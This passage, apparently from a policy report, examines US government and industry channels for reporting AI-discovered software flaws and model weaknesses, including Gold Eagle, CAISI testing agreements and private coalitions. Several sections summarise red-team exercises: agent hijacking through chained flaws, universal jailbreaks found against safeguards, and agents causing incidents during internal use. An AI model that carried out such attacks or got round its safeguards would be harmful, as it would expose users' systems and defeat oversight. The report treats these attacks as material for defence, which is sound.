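CISA gave the clearest account of Gold Eagle's workings in a fact sheet on 14 August. It described a "software capability" that prepares reports for the existing disclosure program. Based on the accounts of the fact sheet in ExecutiveGov and Cybersecurity Dive, a report goes through four stages:

1. Ingestion: Gold Eagle takes in reports of flaws that people found with the help of AI, in large numbers.
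2. Validation: it screens them for flaws that are real.
3. Removal of duplicates: it merges reports of the same flaw.
4. Disclosure: if a report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE.

Once Gold Eagle passes on a case, CISA follows its ordinary procedure, including talks with the product's maker and a public advisory. Suppose a laboratory's model finds 400 apparent flaws in open-source libraries. If 100 are false alarms and other companies have already reported another 60, Gold Eagle should pass on at most 240 new cases. CISA does not appear to have explained what happens to a valid report that does not meet the disclosure requirements, or whether its sender gets an answer.

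VINCE needed such an addition because AI produces so many reports. The ordinary way to report a flaw, the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, suits a person who has found one problem. It allows 20,000 characters for the description and one file of up to 10 MB, and it accepts several flaws together only if they affect the same product. A laboratory with findings in 300 libraries would have to fill in 300 forms. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein quotes CISA as telling companies to keep using VINCE for "traditional vulnerability disclosure", which suggests that CISA intended Gold Eagle for bulk reports.

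Accounts differ slightly on where Gold Eagle ends and VINCE begins. At the launch in July, officials presented VINCE as the clearinghouse's intake system. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive in August that VINCE would take in the reports and use automation and AI to analyse and rank them for the CERT Coordination Center, which Moussouris thinks has too few analysts for the job. CISA says the reports are sorted before they reach VINCE. In both versions, software sorts the reports before they enter the disclosure process.

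The platform's name has caused more confusion. The Record and CyberScoop called it "VINTS", and CyberScoop reported that it was new. But both outlets gave its full name as the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, which is the full name of VINCE, a platform older than Gold Eagle. The CERT Coordination Center's documentation, *Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE)*, describes a web platform that the center developed and uses for its own disclosure work.

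However, CISA planned to launch a new version, VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026, according to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's reporting form. Reporters on the July press call may have heard "VINCE-NT" as "VINTS", which would also explain why one of them thought the platform was new. Neither CISA nor the institute seems to have confirmed this.

Under the notice, people reporting flaws could still use the old portal to contact the CERT Coordination Center, but after 17 November every report meant for CISA had to go through VINCE-NT, where CISA would also manage its own cases. If the switch happened on schedule, a laboratory that still uses the old portal will reach the center at Carnegie Mellon but should not expect CISA to act. It is unclear whether Gold Eagle now opens its cases in VINCE-NT.

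It is also uncertain who can use Gold Eagle directly. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that anyone could report flaws to the program through VINCE, but McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative*, a law firm's summary, said Gold Eagle was not yet available for public use. Perhaps anyone can report a single flaw through VINCE while only selected participants can send reports in bulk. CISA does not appear to have published a rule on who may take part.

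### What Gold Eagle accepts

Gold Eagle handles software vulnerabilities, the only kind of flaw that section 2(d) mentions. CISA describes what it processes as "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", meaning reports produced with the help of AI, whatever software the flaw is in. The clearinghouse's task includes ordinary flaws in an AI company's programs, such as a bug in the software that runs a chatbot that lets one customer read another's files.

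It is harder to tell where to report a jailbreak. CISA does not appear to have stated whether Gold Eagle accepts model weaknesses. Its legal authority is probably broad enough to cover them, but the published design does not show that Gold Eagle can test a jailbreak, which would require access to the model. FLARE-AI, which connects to VINCE separately, is a clearer route.

Lawyers at Wiley Rein distinguish between reporting a flaw that AI has found and reporting an active cybersecurity incident, which should still go through the existing incident channels. On that reading, incidents caused by AI agents do not belong in Gold Eagle. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a laboratory might therefore have to make two reports. It could send Gold Eagle any unknown software flaw that its agents had exploited, but it would have to report the intrusion itself through CISA's incident form or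 to the FBI. Neither report would be designed to show CAISI how the agents had behaved.

Evidence that criminals are misusing a model does not fit either, although CyberScoop described Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse for "AI cyber threat information". Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, told the outlet that some existing channels for threat information could probably be copied for AI threats. He said an AI-written phishing email may be no different from any other, or it may have new features that defenders need to share in a different way.

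### Participants, volumes and patches

The government has published very little about what Gold Eagle has done. In July the White House announced that it had "already begun to intake and prioritize" flaws from several industries, but gave no number. A senior official told CyberScoop that AI had brought a "step function change" in the scale of discovery, which describes the problem rather than the clearinghouse's work. As of December 2026, the government does not appear to have released any count of reports received, cases opened or patches completed.

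The participants are mostly unknown as well. Officials mentioned open-source partners and critical infrastructure companies without naming them. Cybersecurity Dive noted that they had not identified the AI firms either, although Anthropic had said it would take part. At the launch, the administration did not specify which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In August, CISA said it was helping to run Gold Eagle and explained how it fits with VINCE, but this left unclear who is in charge day to day.

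The most important gap is in warning operators. At the launch, the senior official told The Record that a team of industry and government engineers was already working to triage and fix flaws, but that administrators were still creating a system to share the flaws with those affected without leaks. The administrators have reason to be careful, as CyberScoop's *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* reported a break-in at a Treasury bureau in November. But the case for a federal clearinghouse depends heavily on its ability to warn the water utility that nobody else will warn. Without a working distribution system, Gold Eagle would mainly sort flaws for CISA's disclosure program, which would help maintainers much more than operators.

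Moussouris recommended in Luta Security's post that anyone starting such a program first measure how many flaws get fixed, how long patches take and how often the same bugs return. Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the flaws it has reported and the number fixed, though she found that it was out of date. The Treasury and CISA do not appear to have published any similar measurements from before July. Without that baseline, a large number of patches in 2027 would not show how many would have been released without the program.

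## The case for a direct line between laboratories and model evaluators

Gold Eagle's published design suits flaws in ordinary software. Someone has to run an AI model to judge a weakness in it or a sudden gain in its abilities. That is the main argument for sending such findings first to CAISI and the NSA, which test models, and letting them brief the agencies that defend networks.

Suppose a laboratory's new model solves 90% of a set of hacking exercises, up from 30% for its predecessor. A network defender can do little with those scores. An evaluator with access to the model could test it on a copy of a hospital's network, compare it with other companies' models, and check whether its safeguards stop hostile users from getting its help with hacking. CISA would then know whether to warn hospitals and what to warn them about.

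A central evaluator could also test whether a jailbreak found in one company's model works on its rivals' models, since developers do not appear to warn each other. CAISI has agreements with five developers, so it is one of the few bodies that could check all their models. The public cannot tell whether the agreements' confidentiality terms allow this.

To evaluate an agent, the evaluator needs the laboratory's records as well as the model. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can pass that check and still make a serious mistake along the way, which evaluators can find only in the full list of its steps.

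Some judgements also depend on knowledge that laboratories lack. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier (a program that sorts conversations) that the company developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration to detect nuclear misuse of its Claude models. The agency looks after the country's nuclear weapons and knows far better than any software company which questions should cause alarm.

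### CAISI's agreements with five developers

The first agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum that gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release, according to ANSI's *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). The memoranda also provided for joint research on measuring models' capabilities and risks and on reducing those risks. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) described the access as ongoing and added that the institute planned to give the companies safety feedback. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

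On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

None of the parties appears to have published the current agreements, so the public has to rely on the announcements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* mentions pre-release evaluation, post-release assessment, research, information-sharing and tests in classified environments. According to the announcement, CAISI drafted the agreements to be flexible so that it could respond quickly as AI advances.

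The agreements let CAISI keep testing a model after its release. But if Google's engineers discover a jailbreak six weeks after a launch, no published term requires them to tell CAISI. The information-sharing term might cover it, but the announcement gives no deadline, contact point or list of findings to report. It links the term to voluntary product improvements and to the government's understanding of what AI can do.

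CAISI had completed at least 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month if the count starts with the agreements of August 2024. The announcement does not break the figure down by company or show how many evaluations led a developer to repair something.

Evaluators from other agencies can take part in the tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Its subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, and conventional military capabilities. In a classified setting, these specialists can use what the government knows about foreign weapons programs and hacking operations. But classification may slow feedback to developers, because an engineer without a security clearance cannot read a classified result and someone must first write an unclassified version. CAISI does not appear to have published how many of its tests were classified, or how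 it passes the results to developers.

### The joint tests of 2025

The most detailed public evidence on how the agreements work comes from tests that CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), completed in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of the tests on 12 September that year.

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the product after its release. CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that, in some circumstances, would have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites.

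CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a way of misleading the agent itself, and the whole attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

CAISI's own experts dismissed the two flaws at first, and anyone who had only read a description of them would probably have done the same. The experts changed their minds after further work on the running product, which is good evidence that such findings should go to people who have access to the system.

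The one-day repair is weaker evidence. The figure comes from OpenAI, covers a single case and is counted from when CAISI reported the attack, not from when CAISI first noticed the flaws. OpenAI could also make the repair on its own servers, so no hospital or bank had to install anything. CAISI's own notice, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (NIST, 2025), credits its research with concrete security improvements but refers readers to the companies' posts for details.

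UK AISI's work with OpenAI comes closer to a continuous channel. It began in May 2025 and concerned the safeguards that stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. OpenAI deliberately did not tie it to a single launch, and the work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again.

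OpenAI gave the British testers much more access than an ordinary customer gets: unreleased safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, internal policy documents and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would otherwise have locked the testers out. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI changed its product in response to some, corrected how it enforced its policies in response to others, and retrained its classifiers where they had missed something. It did not publish how long these fixes took.

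By the end, the UK AI Security Institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but this took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one. The institute says such work is meant both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers secure their systems.

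Anthropic let CAISI and UK AISI test several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. Testers could see the classifiers' scores in real time, so they could tell whether an attack was getting closer to success. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the teams were in daily contact during critical phases and that testers found vulnerabilities both before and after release. After one universal jailbreak, the company restructured its safeguards because a patch would have blocked that attack but left similar ones open. Anthropic did not separate CAISI's findings from UK AISI's. It also gave no repair times, though the restructuring presumably took much longer than a day.

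In most of these cases, the government found the flaw and told the laboratory. A continuous channel must also carry the laboratory's findings to the government, and the two accounts contain little about that. The main exception is Anthropic, which gave the testers a record of vulnerabilities it had already documented and details of how its safeguards worked. It did so to help them choose where to attack, but the example shows that a laboratory will share a list of its own weaknesses with evaluators it trusts.

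### Section 3 of the executive order

Executive Order 14409 adds a route through the NSA for models with advanced hacking skills. According to the text in the Federal Register, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the design of a classified benchmarking process, which measures those skills, and of a voluntary framework for developers. A model would pass through them roughly as follows:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model.
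2. The agencies assess its cyber capabilities with the classified benchmark.
3. The NSA Director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government work together to select those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

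The developer can decline at any point, and section 3(c) rules out reading the order as a licensing requirement. If the developer gives access, the order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against leaks by insiders. The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does.

The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". This is the closest section 3 comes to requiring a reply, and it lets officials decide when to share and in how much detail. The assessments cover only cyber capability. The order has no equivalent for a new jailbreak or for evidence that criminals are using a model.

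A laboratory whose model suddenly improves cannot tell how close the model is to a secret threshold without asking. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests copying export controls. For decades, the government published simple technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies could work out their obligations while its assessment methods stayed classified. A public limit on computing power or capability could do the same for AI. It would be crude, since a model can get better at hacking without using more computing power, but a laboratory could apply it immediately.

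In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centers check the assessments. One of her candidates is the Software Engineering Institute, which runs VINCE. These centers do not depend on developers' money and already have secure facilities. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time. A 30-day review could probably accommodate the delay, but a report of a jailbreak already circulating should not have to wait for a second assessment.

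### What the government has put into practice since August 2026

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had met the order's deadline of 1 August but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use the framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the testing metrics are also secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and it does not appear to have been published since.

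The White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Semafor also cited a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the most capable American models and exempt cheaper ones. If that is right, the framework will miss some misuse, because criminals often do not need the best model.

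Officials were already reviewing models informally before August. De Mooy writes that OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks, and she describes a list of approved organisations whose selection criteria nobody has published. She thinks the companies cooperated because resisting government pressure would have hurt them more. The episode shows that the government can influence a release without a published framework, but outsiders do not know what the agencies tested or what OpenAI learned from them.

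CAISI offers little more evidence. The Associated Press reported that by November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. UK AISI's work is easier to follow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the institute's evaluations of the model's alignment and of its monitorability, or how well an overseer can detect what the model is doing.

Even long-standing cooperation can lapse. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI's pre-release testing and limited access to selected US organisations. A later test could still find problems, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. CAISI's agreements are also voluntary, so a developer could withhold a model from CAISI too.

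Another presidential directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, is not tied to releases. Signed by Trump on 5 June, it instructs the NSA, through its AI Security Center, and several other agencies to help industry protect data centers and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could include information-sharing, joint testing and technical support. The memorandum is the nearest thing to a legal basis for year-round contact with the NSA, but its aim of securing the technology is narrower than hearing about everything that goes wrong with it. The NSA does not appear to have published what it has done under the memorandum.

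### Findings between releases

The main weakness of these arrangements is that most are timed to model releases. Criminals usually can't use a model until it goes on sale, which is also when outsiders start looking for jailbreaks. The alleged jailbreak that led the government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 came within days of the model's launch. Laboratories also use new models internally before releasing them, and an agent can cause an incident during that use, before the 30 days have begun. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra devotes a section to this practice.

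| Event at the laboratory | What the published arrangements provide |
|---|---|
| It prepares to release a stronger model | CAISI can test the model, and the government can have it for up to 30 days if it is covered |
| The model is on sale | CAISI can go on testing it |
| Staff find a new jailbreak | No published term requires them to tell CAISI or the NSA |
| Staff catch criminals using the model | No published term requires a report; the laboratory may contact CISA or the FBI |
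| A model in internal use gains new hacking skills | The laboratory may ask whether the model is covered, but does not have to |

If a laboratory releases three covered models a year and gives the government the full 30 days each time, those periods add up to 90 days, or about a quarter of the year. If weaknesses are found at a steady rate, about three in four will be found outside those periods. Even during them, the evaluators will be busy with the new model while the public and criminals are using the old one.

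CAISI's continuing access reduces the problem, because its staff may find some of these weaknesses themselves. But they do only about two evaluations a month across all developers, so they will probably find far fewer than the laboratories, which monitor their own products constantly. The weekly and daily contacts of 2025 gave laboratory staff an obvious person to tell. Both companies described the work as ongoing in September 2025, but neither mentioned an obligation to report new weaknesses through those contacts.

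The Congressional Research Service also warns that major developers may decline to take part, that the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to reveal a risk. It says companies that do take part may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and the results of their own attack tests. A laboratory that reports weaknesses weekly could face such questions each time, so some may prefer to wait for the next scheduled review.

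### Evaluators inside laboratories, promises to notify, and shared pipelines

One proposal is to place evaluators inside the laboratories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

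An evaluator who works inside a laboratory could see models in internal use before launch, read the agents' logs and hear about a new jailbreak on the day staff find it. But these evaluators would come from private organisations, so CISA would benefit from what they learn about a serious jailbreak only if their contracts let them report it to CAISI. The Associated Press noted that the companies can also limit outside evaluators' access or dispense with them. In the same report, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role that would leave for government testing. A sensible division would have the embedded evaluators watch one laboratory closely while CAISI compares laboratories and runs the classified tests, provided the evaluators may report to CAISI without asking the company first.

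CAISI could send its own staff instead, but it would struggle to pay for them. Placing two evaluators with each of its five developers would take $3 million a year out of a budget of $10 million, if each evaluator cost $300,000. UK AISI's budget is about eight times as large as CAISI's.

It would be easier for laboratories to promise to notify the government of serious jailbreaks as soon as they confirm them. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists CAISI and UK AISI among the organisations that have tested its models, and a duty to notify would be a modest addition to that relationship. The promise would have to name an agency and a contact, set a deadline, and define "serious", which is difficult while the severity scale for jailbreaks is still a draft that the companies are writing themselves. In return, CAISI would have to promise at least to acknowledge each report and say whether the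 same jailbreak works on other models.

A company can drop a public promise at any time. Putting the same terms into the CAISI agreements would make them harder to abandon quietly, and CAISI has already renegotiated two of the five agreements. This would not require a new agency, although the companies' lawyers would first ask how far the law protects the information companies send.

Agencies other than CAISI also need evidence of misuse. In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (April 2026), Kertai and Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called for shared threat-intelligence pipelines that would show agencies early how attackers are using AI. They also called for joint testing environments where agencies and laboratories would try models in realistic attack scenarios. If a laboratory reported through the pipeline that criminals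 were using its model in a new way, evaluators could reproduce the method in the testing environment, find out which defenses stop it, and send CISA a warning that operators could act on.

Kertai and Castro do not specify who would run the pipelines, what laboratories would put into them or how quickly agencies would respond. They propose a one-time $500 million matching program, 50 times CAISI's annual budget, but the money would go towards finding and reducing vulnerabilities in critical or widely used systems. Participants in Automated Indicator Sharing struggled to find the records that mattered to them, which suggests that the technical connection is the easier part of sharing information.

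## The case for industry exchanges and the existing disclosure system

Some security specialists doubt that laboratories need a new federal channel. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of Corridor, which works on AI coding security, told Cybersecurity Dive that he saw "no need for the government to step in here" because private companies were already doing the work well. He accepts that someone in government should warn people about flaws, but Congress gave that job to CISA. The Trump administration has since cut CISA's staff and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. Stamos would rehire the staff and rebuild the partnerships.

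Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, questioned why the government needed a separate clearinghouse when it could have given more money to existing structures for sharing vulnerabilities. His alternative still leaves room for a large federal role, since CISA sponsors VINCE, one of those structures. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, CISA presents Gold Eagle as an addition to VINCE that supplements private work rather than replacing it, which partly answers his objection. But the executive order provided no money, so his question about funding still stands.

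Chris Meserole made a similar case to a House subcommittee two days after President Trump signed the order. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he argued that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating institutions from scratch. He also considered the laboratories' voluntary channels with CAISI worth strengthening, so his position is compatible with sharing information directly with evaluators.

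Stamos and Meserole have a stake in the private programs. Corridor is a founding member of Athena, a coalition that pools and repairs flaws, according to Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches*. They also have inside knowledge of the programs, and readers can partly check their claims against the programs' published terms.

### How findings leave Glasswing and Daybreak

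Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave its Mythos model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Partners use the model to search their own code and the open-source code they depend on.

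When Anthropic itself finds a flaw, it reports it to the software's maintainers. For many of the flaws still awaiting repair at the launch, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the details. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had them in April. Until then, nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, so it gives defenders nothing to act on.

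Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, including any fixed flaws it could disclose. It published an initial update on 22 May, 45 days after the launch. Such a report can help other companies plan similar work, but it is much less useful as a warning because Anthropic has to leave out the flaws that attackers could still exploit.

By the time of the launch, Anthropic had been talking to US officials about what Mythos could do in attack and defense. An agency could learn from those briefings to expect many software flaws, but a briefing on a model's abilities does not identify which library in a hospital's software is flawed. Anthropic offered to work with federal, state and local representatives but did not name an agency that would receive findings.

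At first, confidentiality agreements also limited what partners could tell others. Anthropic revised the terms in May 2026 to let partners share findings and best practices with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Tech Brew. Anthropic said partners had originally asked for the confidentiality. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote in a letter that month that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

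The change matters a good deal for a continuous channel, because a bank that finds a flaw in a library that hospitals also use may now warn the hospitals or CISA. But it does not have to, and its lawyers may still advise it to tell only the maintainer. Tech Brew also listed the Pentagon among Glasswing's participants, although Anthropic does not appear to have given it any role in passing findings to civilian agencies.

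In October 2026 Anthropic began moving Glasswing's members into the "Specialized Access" tier of a larger program that lets security teams apply for different levels of access. The change will give more defenders access to strong models, but it will also make it harder for the government to know whom to ask about new flaws, because a growing pool of applicants is harder to contact than a list of about 50 organisations. Anthropic did not mention any new reporting terms when it announced the change.

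OpenAI's counterpart is called Daybreak. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it planned to use Daybreak to widen access to its models and loosen their restrictions on cyber work. According to CX Today's *Athena Coalition Aims to Keep AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Out of Customer-Facing Systems*, Athena members contribute findings from both Daybreak and Glasswing. It is unclear whether OpenAI asks Daybreak's users to report anything to a federal agency.

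### Akrites, Athena and Lightwell

Companies can take findings from these models to several new industry bodies. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, announced one of them, Akrites, on 25 June with 19 founding members, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its main feature is a shared response team that deals with maintainers on behalf of all members, which should spare maintainers duplicate reports and conflicting patches. As a last resort, Akrites will maintain important packages that no longer have a maintainer.

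Athena, which Chainguard runs, starts earlier in the process. Suppose JPMorgan Chase, which belongs to Glasswing, Athena and Akrites, uses Mythos to find a flaw in the current version of an open-source library. Chainguard's *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks* describes what would happen next:

1. The bank submits the finding through an encrypted portal.
2. Chainguard merges duplicates, traces when the flaw entered the code and lists it in a private, machine-readable feed.
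3. Chainguard builds a repaired version of the library, which members can use for 30 days before disclosure.
4. Partners that sit in front of much of the internet, presumably including members such as Cloudflare and Akamai, start to block attacks on the flaw.
5. Chainguard hands the repair to Akrites, whose team works with the maintainer to put it into the library itself.

If only older versions of the library have the flaw, Chainguard arranges the disclosure itself and gives everyone the patch on disclosure day. Either way, none of the published steps includes reporting the finding to a federal agency. Unless the bank, Chainguard or the Linux Foundation chose to tell CISA earlier, the agency would learn of the flaw at the same time as the public and any attackers who had not found it on their own.

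Lightwell, from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, addresses a different problem. Many companies run old versions of open-source packages because upgrading might break their own software, and maintainers often fix only the newest version. Lightwell's engineers and AI tools adapt the fix to the old version. Red Hat launched the service with a catalogue of more than 6,500 patched packages. A second service, Lightwell Clearinghouse Premier, lets participants submit a flaw and request a fix under embargo.

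| Program | Who can take part | When everyone else gets the repair | Stated link to the US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrites | Organisations that contribute engineers or money | When the project releases it | A promise to coordinate with "government efforts", with no agency named |
| Athena | Organisations that join the coalition | On disclosure day, after members have had 30 days with it | None |
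| Lightwell Clearinghouse Premier | At first, only financial firms that qualify | When the open-source project accepts it | Government is among the sectors it plans to serve later |

These programs are good evidence for Stamos's claim that the private sector is doing the work. They take in findings, merge duplicates and write fixes. Athena says it has validated more than 21,000 previously unknown flaws. IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion to open-source security, which no federal vulnerability disclosure program is likely to match.

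But Ringler's worry about duplication also applies to industry. Companies set up all three programs within a few months, when they could have put the money into the CERT Coordination Center. Mondaq lists another group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which also uses AI tools to find flaws and manage patches. Albert Veli, writing on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), thought Akrites resembled the existing "distros" list, through which the makers of Linux-based systems learn of flaws before the public does. He hoped the two would cooperate, because parallel processes could fragment the community.

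Overlapping membership reduces that danger. Chainguard and Red Hat both belong to Akrites, and Athena hands its repairs to Akrites for disclosure. But a laboratory with a new finding still has to choose where to send it first, and two members that send the same flaw to different places may start duplicate repairs.

### What laboratories tell each other

Akrites, Athena and Lightwell deal with flaws in ordinary software. For weaknesses in AI models, the Frontier Model Forum has run a private exchange since March 2025, when all its member companies signed an agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out what they may share:

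- Vulnerabilities: jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways around a model's safeguards.
- Threats: attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, or a model's ability to act on its own.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks. This qualifies the finding by Longpre and colleagues of little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors. The exchange is confidential, so outside researchers would probably have missed it. The Forum did not publish how many jailbreaks members exchanged, how quickly they exchanged them, or how many models they repaired as a result.

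This exchange could do some of the work on model weaknesses that CAISI might otherwise do. If Anthropic finds a jailbreak and shares it through the Forum, OpenAI and Google can each test it on their own models the same day, with full access and no security clearances. However, each company judges its own model, and CAISI may never learn the result. The exchange also leaves out xAI, which has an agreement with CAISI but is not a member of the Forum. The Forum planned to try sharing with other leading AI companies.

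The definition of a threat also covers only attacks on AI models, while many of the most urgent warnings concern attacks that criminals carry out with a model's help. Suppose a laboratory discovers that a gang has used its model to break into three hospitals and has listed ten more as targets. The Forum's members might learn from the gang's methods, but the ten hospitals that need the warning do not belong to the Forum.

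The Frontier Model Forum's founding mandate included sharing information with governments, and its February update promised further channels to them "as needed". In May the Forum described how a developer might brief an agency on a new capability, an emerging threat or early results from attacks on its own model (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). Such briefings would be voluntary and often informal, and the two sides would agree on what was useful to share. Informal briefings let staff mention a worrying result before they are sure of it. But if an agency hears from only four of six laboratories, it cannot tell whether the other two had nothing to report or had not reported it.

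### CISA's playbook and the AI-ISAC

The government gave laboratories a way to share security information before any of these industry programs began. In January 2025 CISA released a playbook for sharing information about the security of AI systems through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group in which the agency and companies plan cyber defense together. The playbook gives companies voluntary guidance on how to report an incident or vulnerability involving an AI system and which protections apply to the information. It also describes what CISA will do with a report, a subject that the published descriptions of Gold Eagle cover only in part.

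CISA had written instructions for reporting AI flaws and incidents 18 months before Gold Eagle's launch, which supports Stamos's argument that nobody needed to invent a new system. It is hard to tell how often laboratories have used these instructions. CISA also needs enough staff to carry them out, and it has lost many since writing them.

The second planned route was an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, for AI. Banks, water utilities and other industries have long used ISACs to exchange threat information. Under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director were to establish an AI-ISAC. It would be the first ISAC to cover a technology instead of an industry. Cybersecurity Dive expected it to let AI companies compare threats and brief the government, which could then warn businesses.

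On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said that officials were still discussing a draft memo on how to set up the AI information-sharing center and that he knew of no completion date. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he said the government was taking time because it did not want to copy what private groups might already be doing, and because it wanted a design good enough that the industry would not feel the need to build "a separate, parallel group" later. Within five months, the industry had announced Lightwell and Akrites, though they handle software flaws and not the wider threat information that Andersen's center was meant to share.

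As of December 2026, 17 months after the Action Plan, the government does not appear to have opened its AI-ISAC. A private body with the same name is separate from the center that the Action Plan ordered. Laboratories should treat the federal AI-ISAC as a plan until an agency publishes an address for reports.

The administration has meanwhile taken almost the opposite approach to the one Stamos recommends. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later, Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that CISA was still missing from public discussions of the group, and that experts thought it might struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.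 On 12 November, the task force's members discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

### Small operators and classified threats

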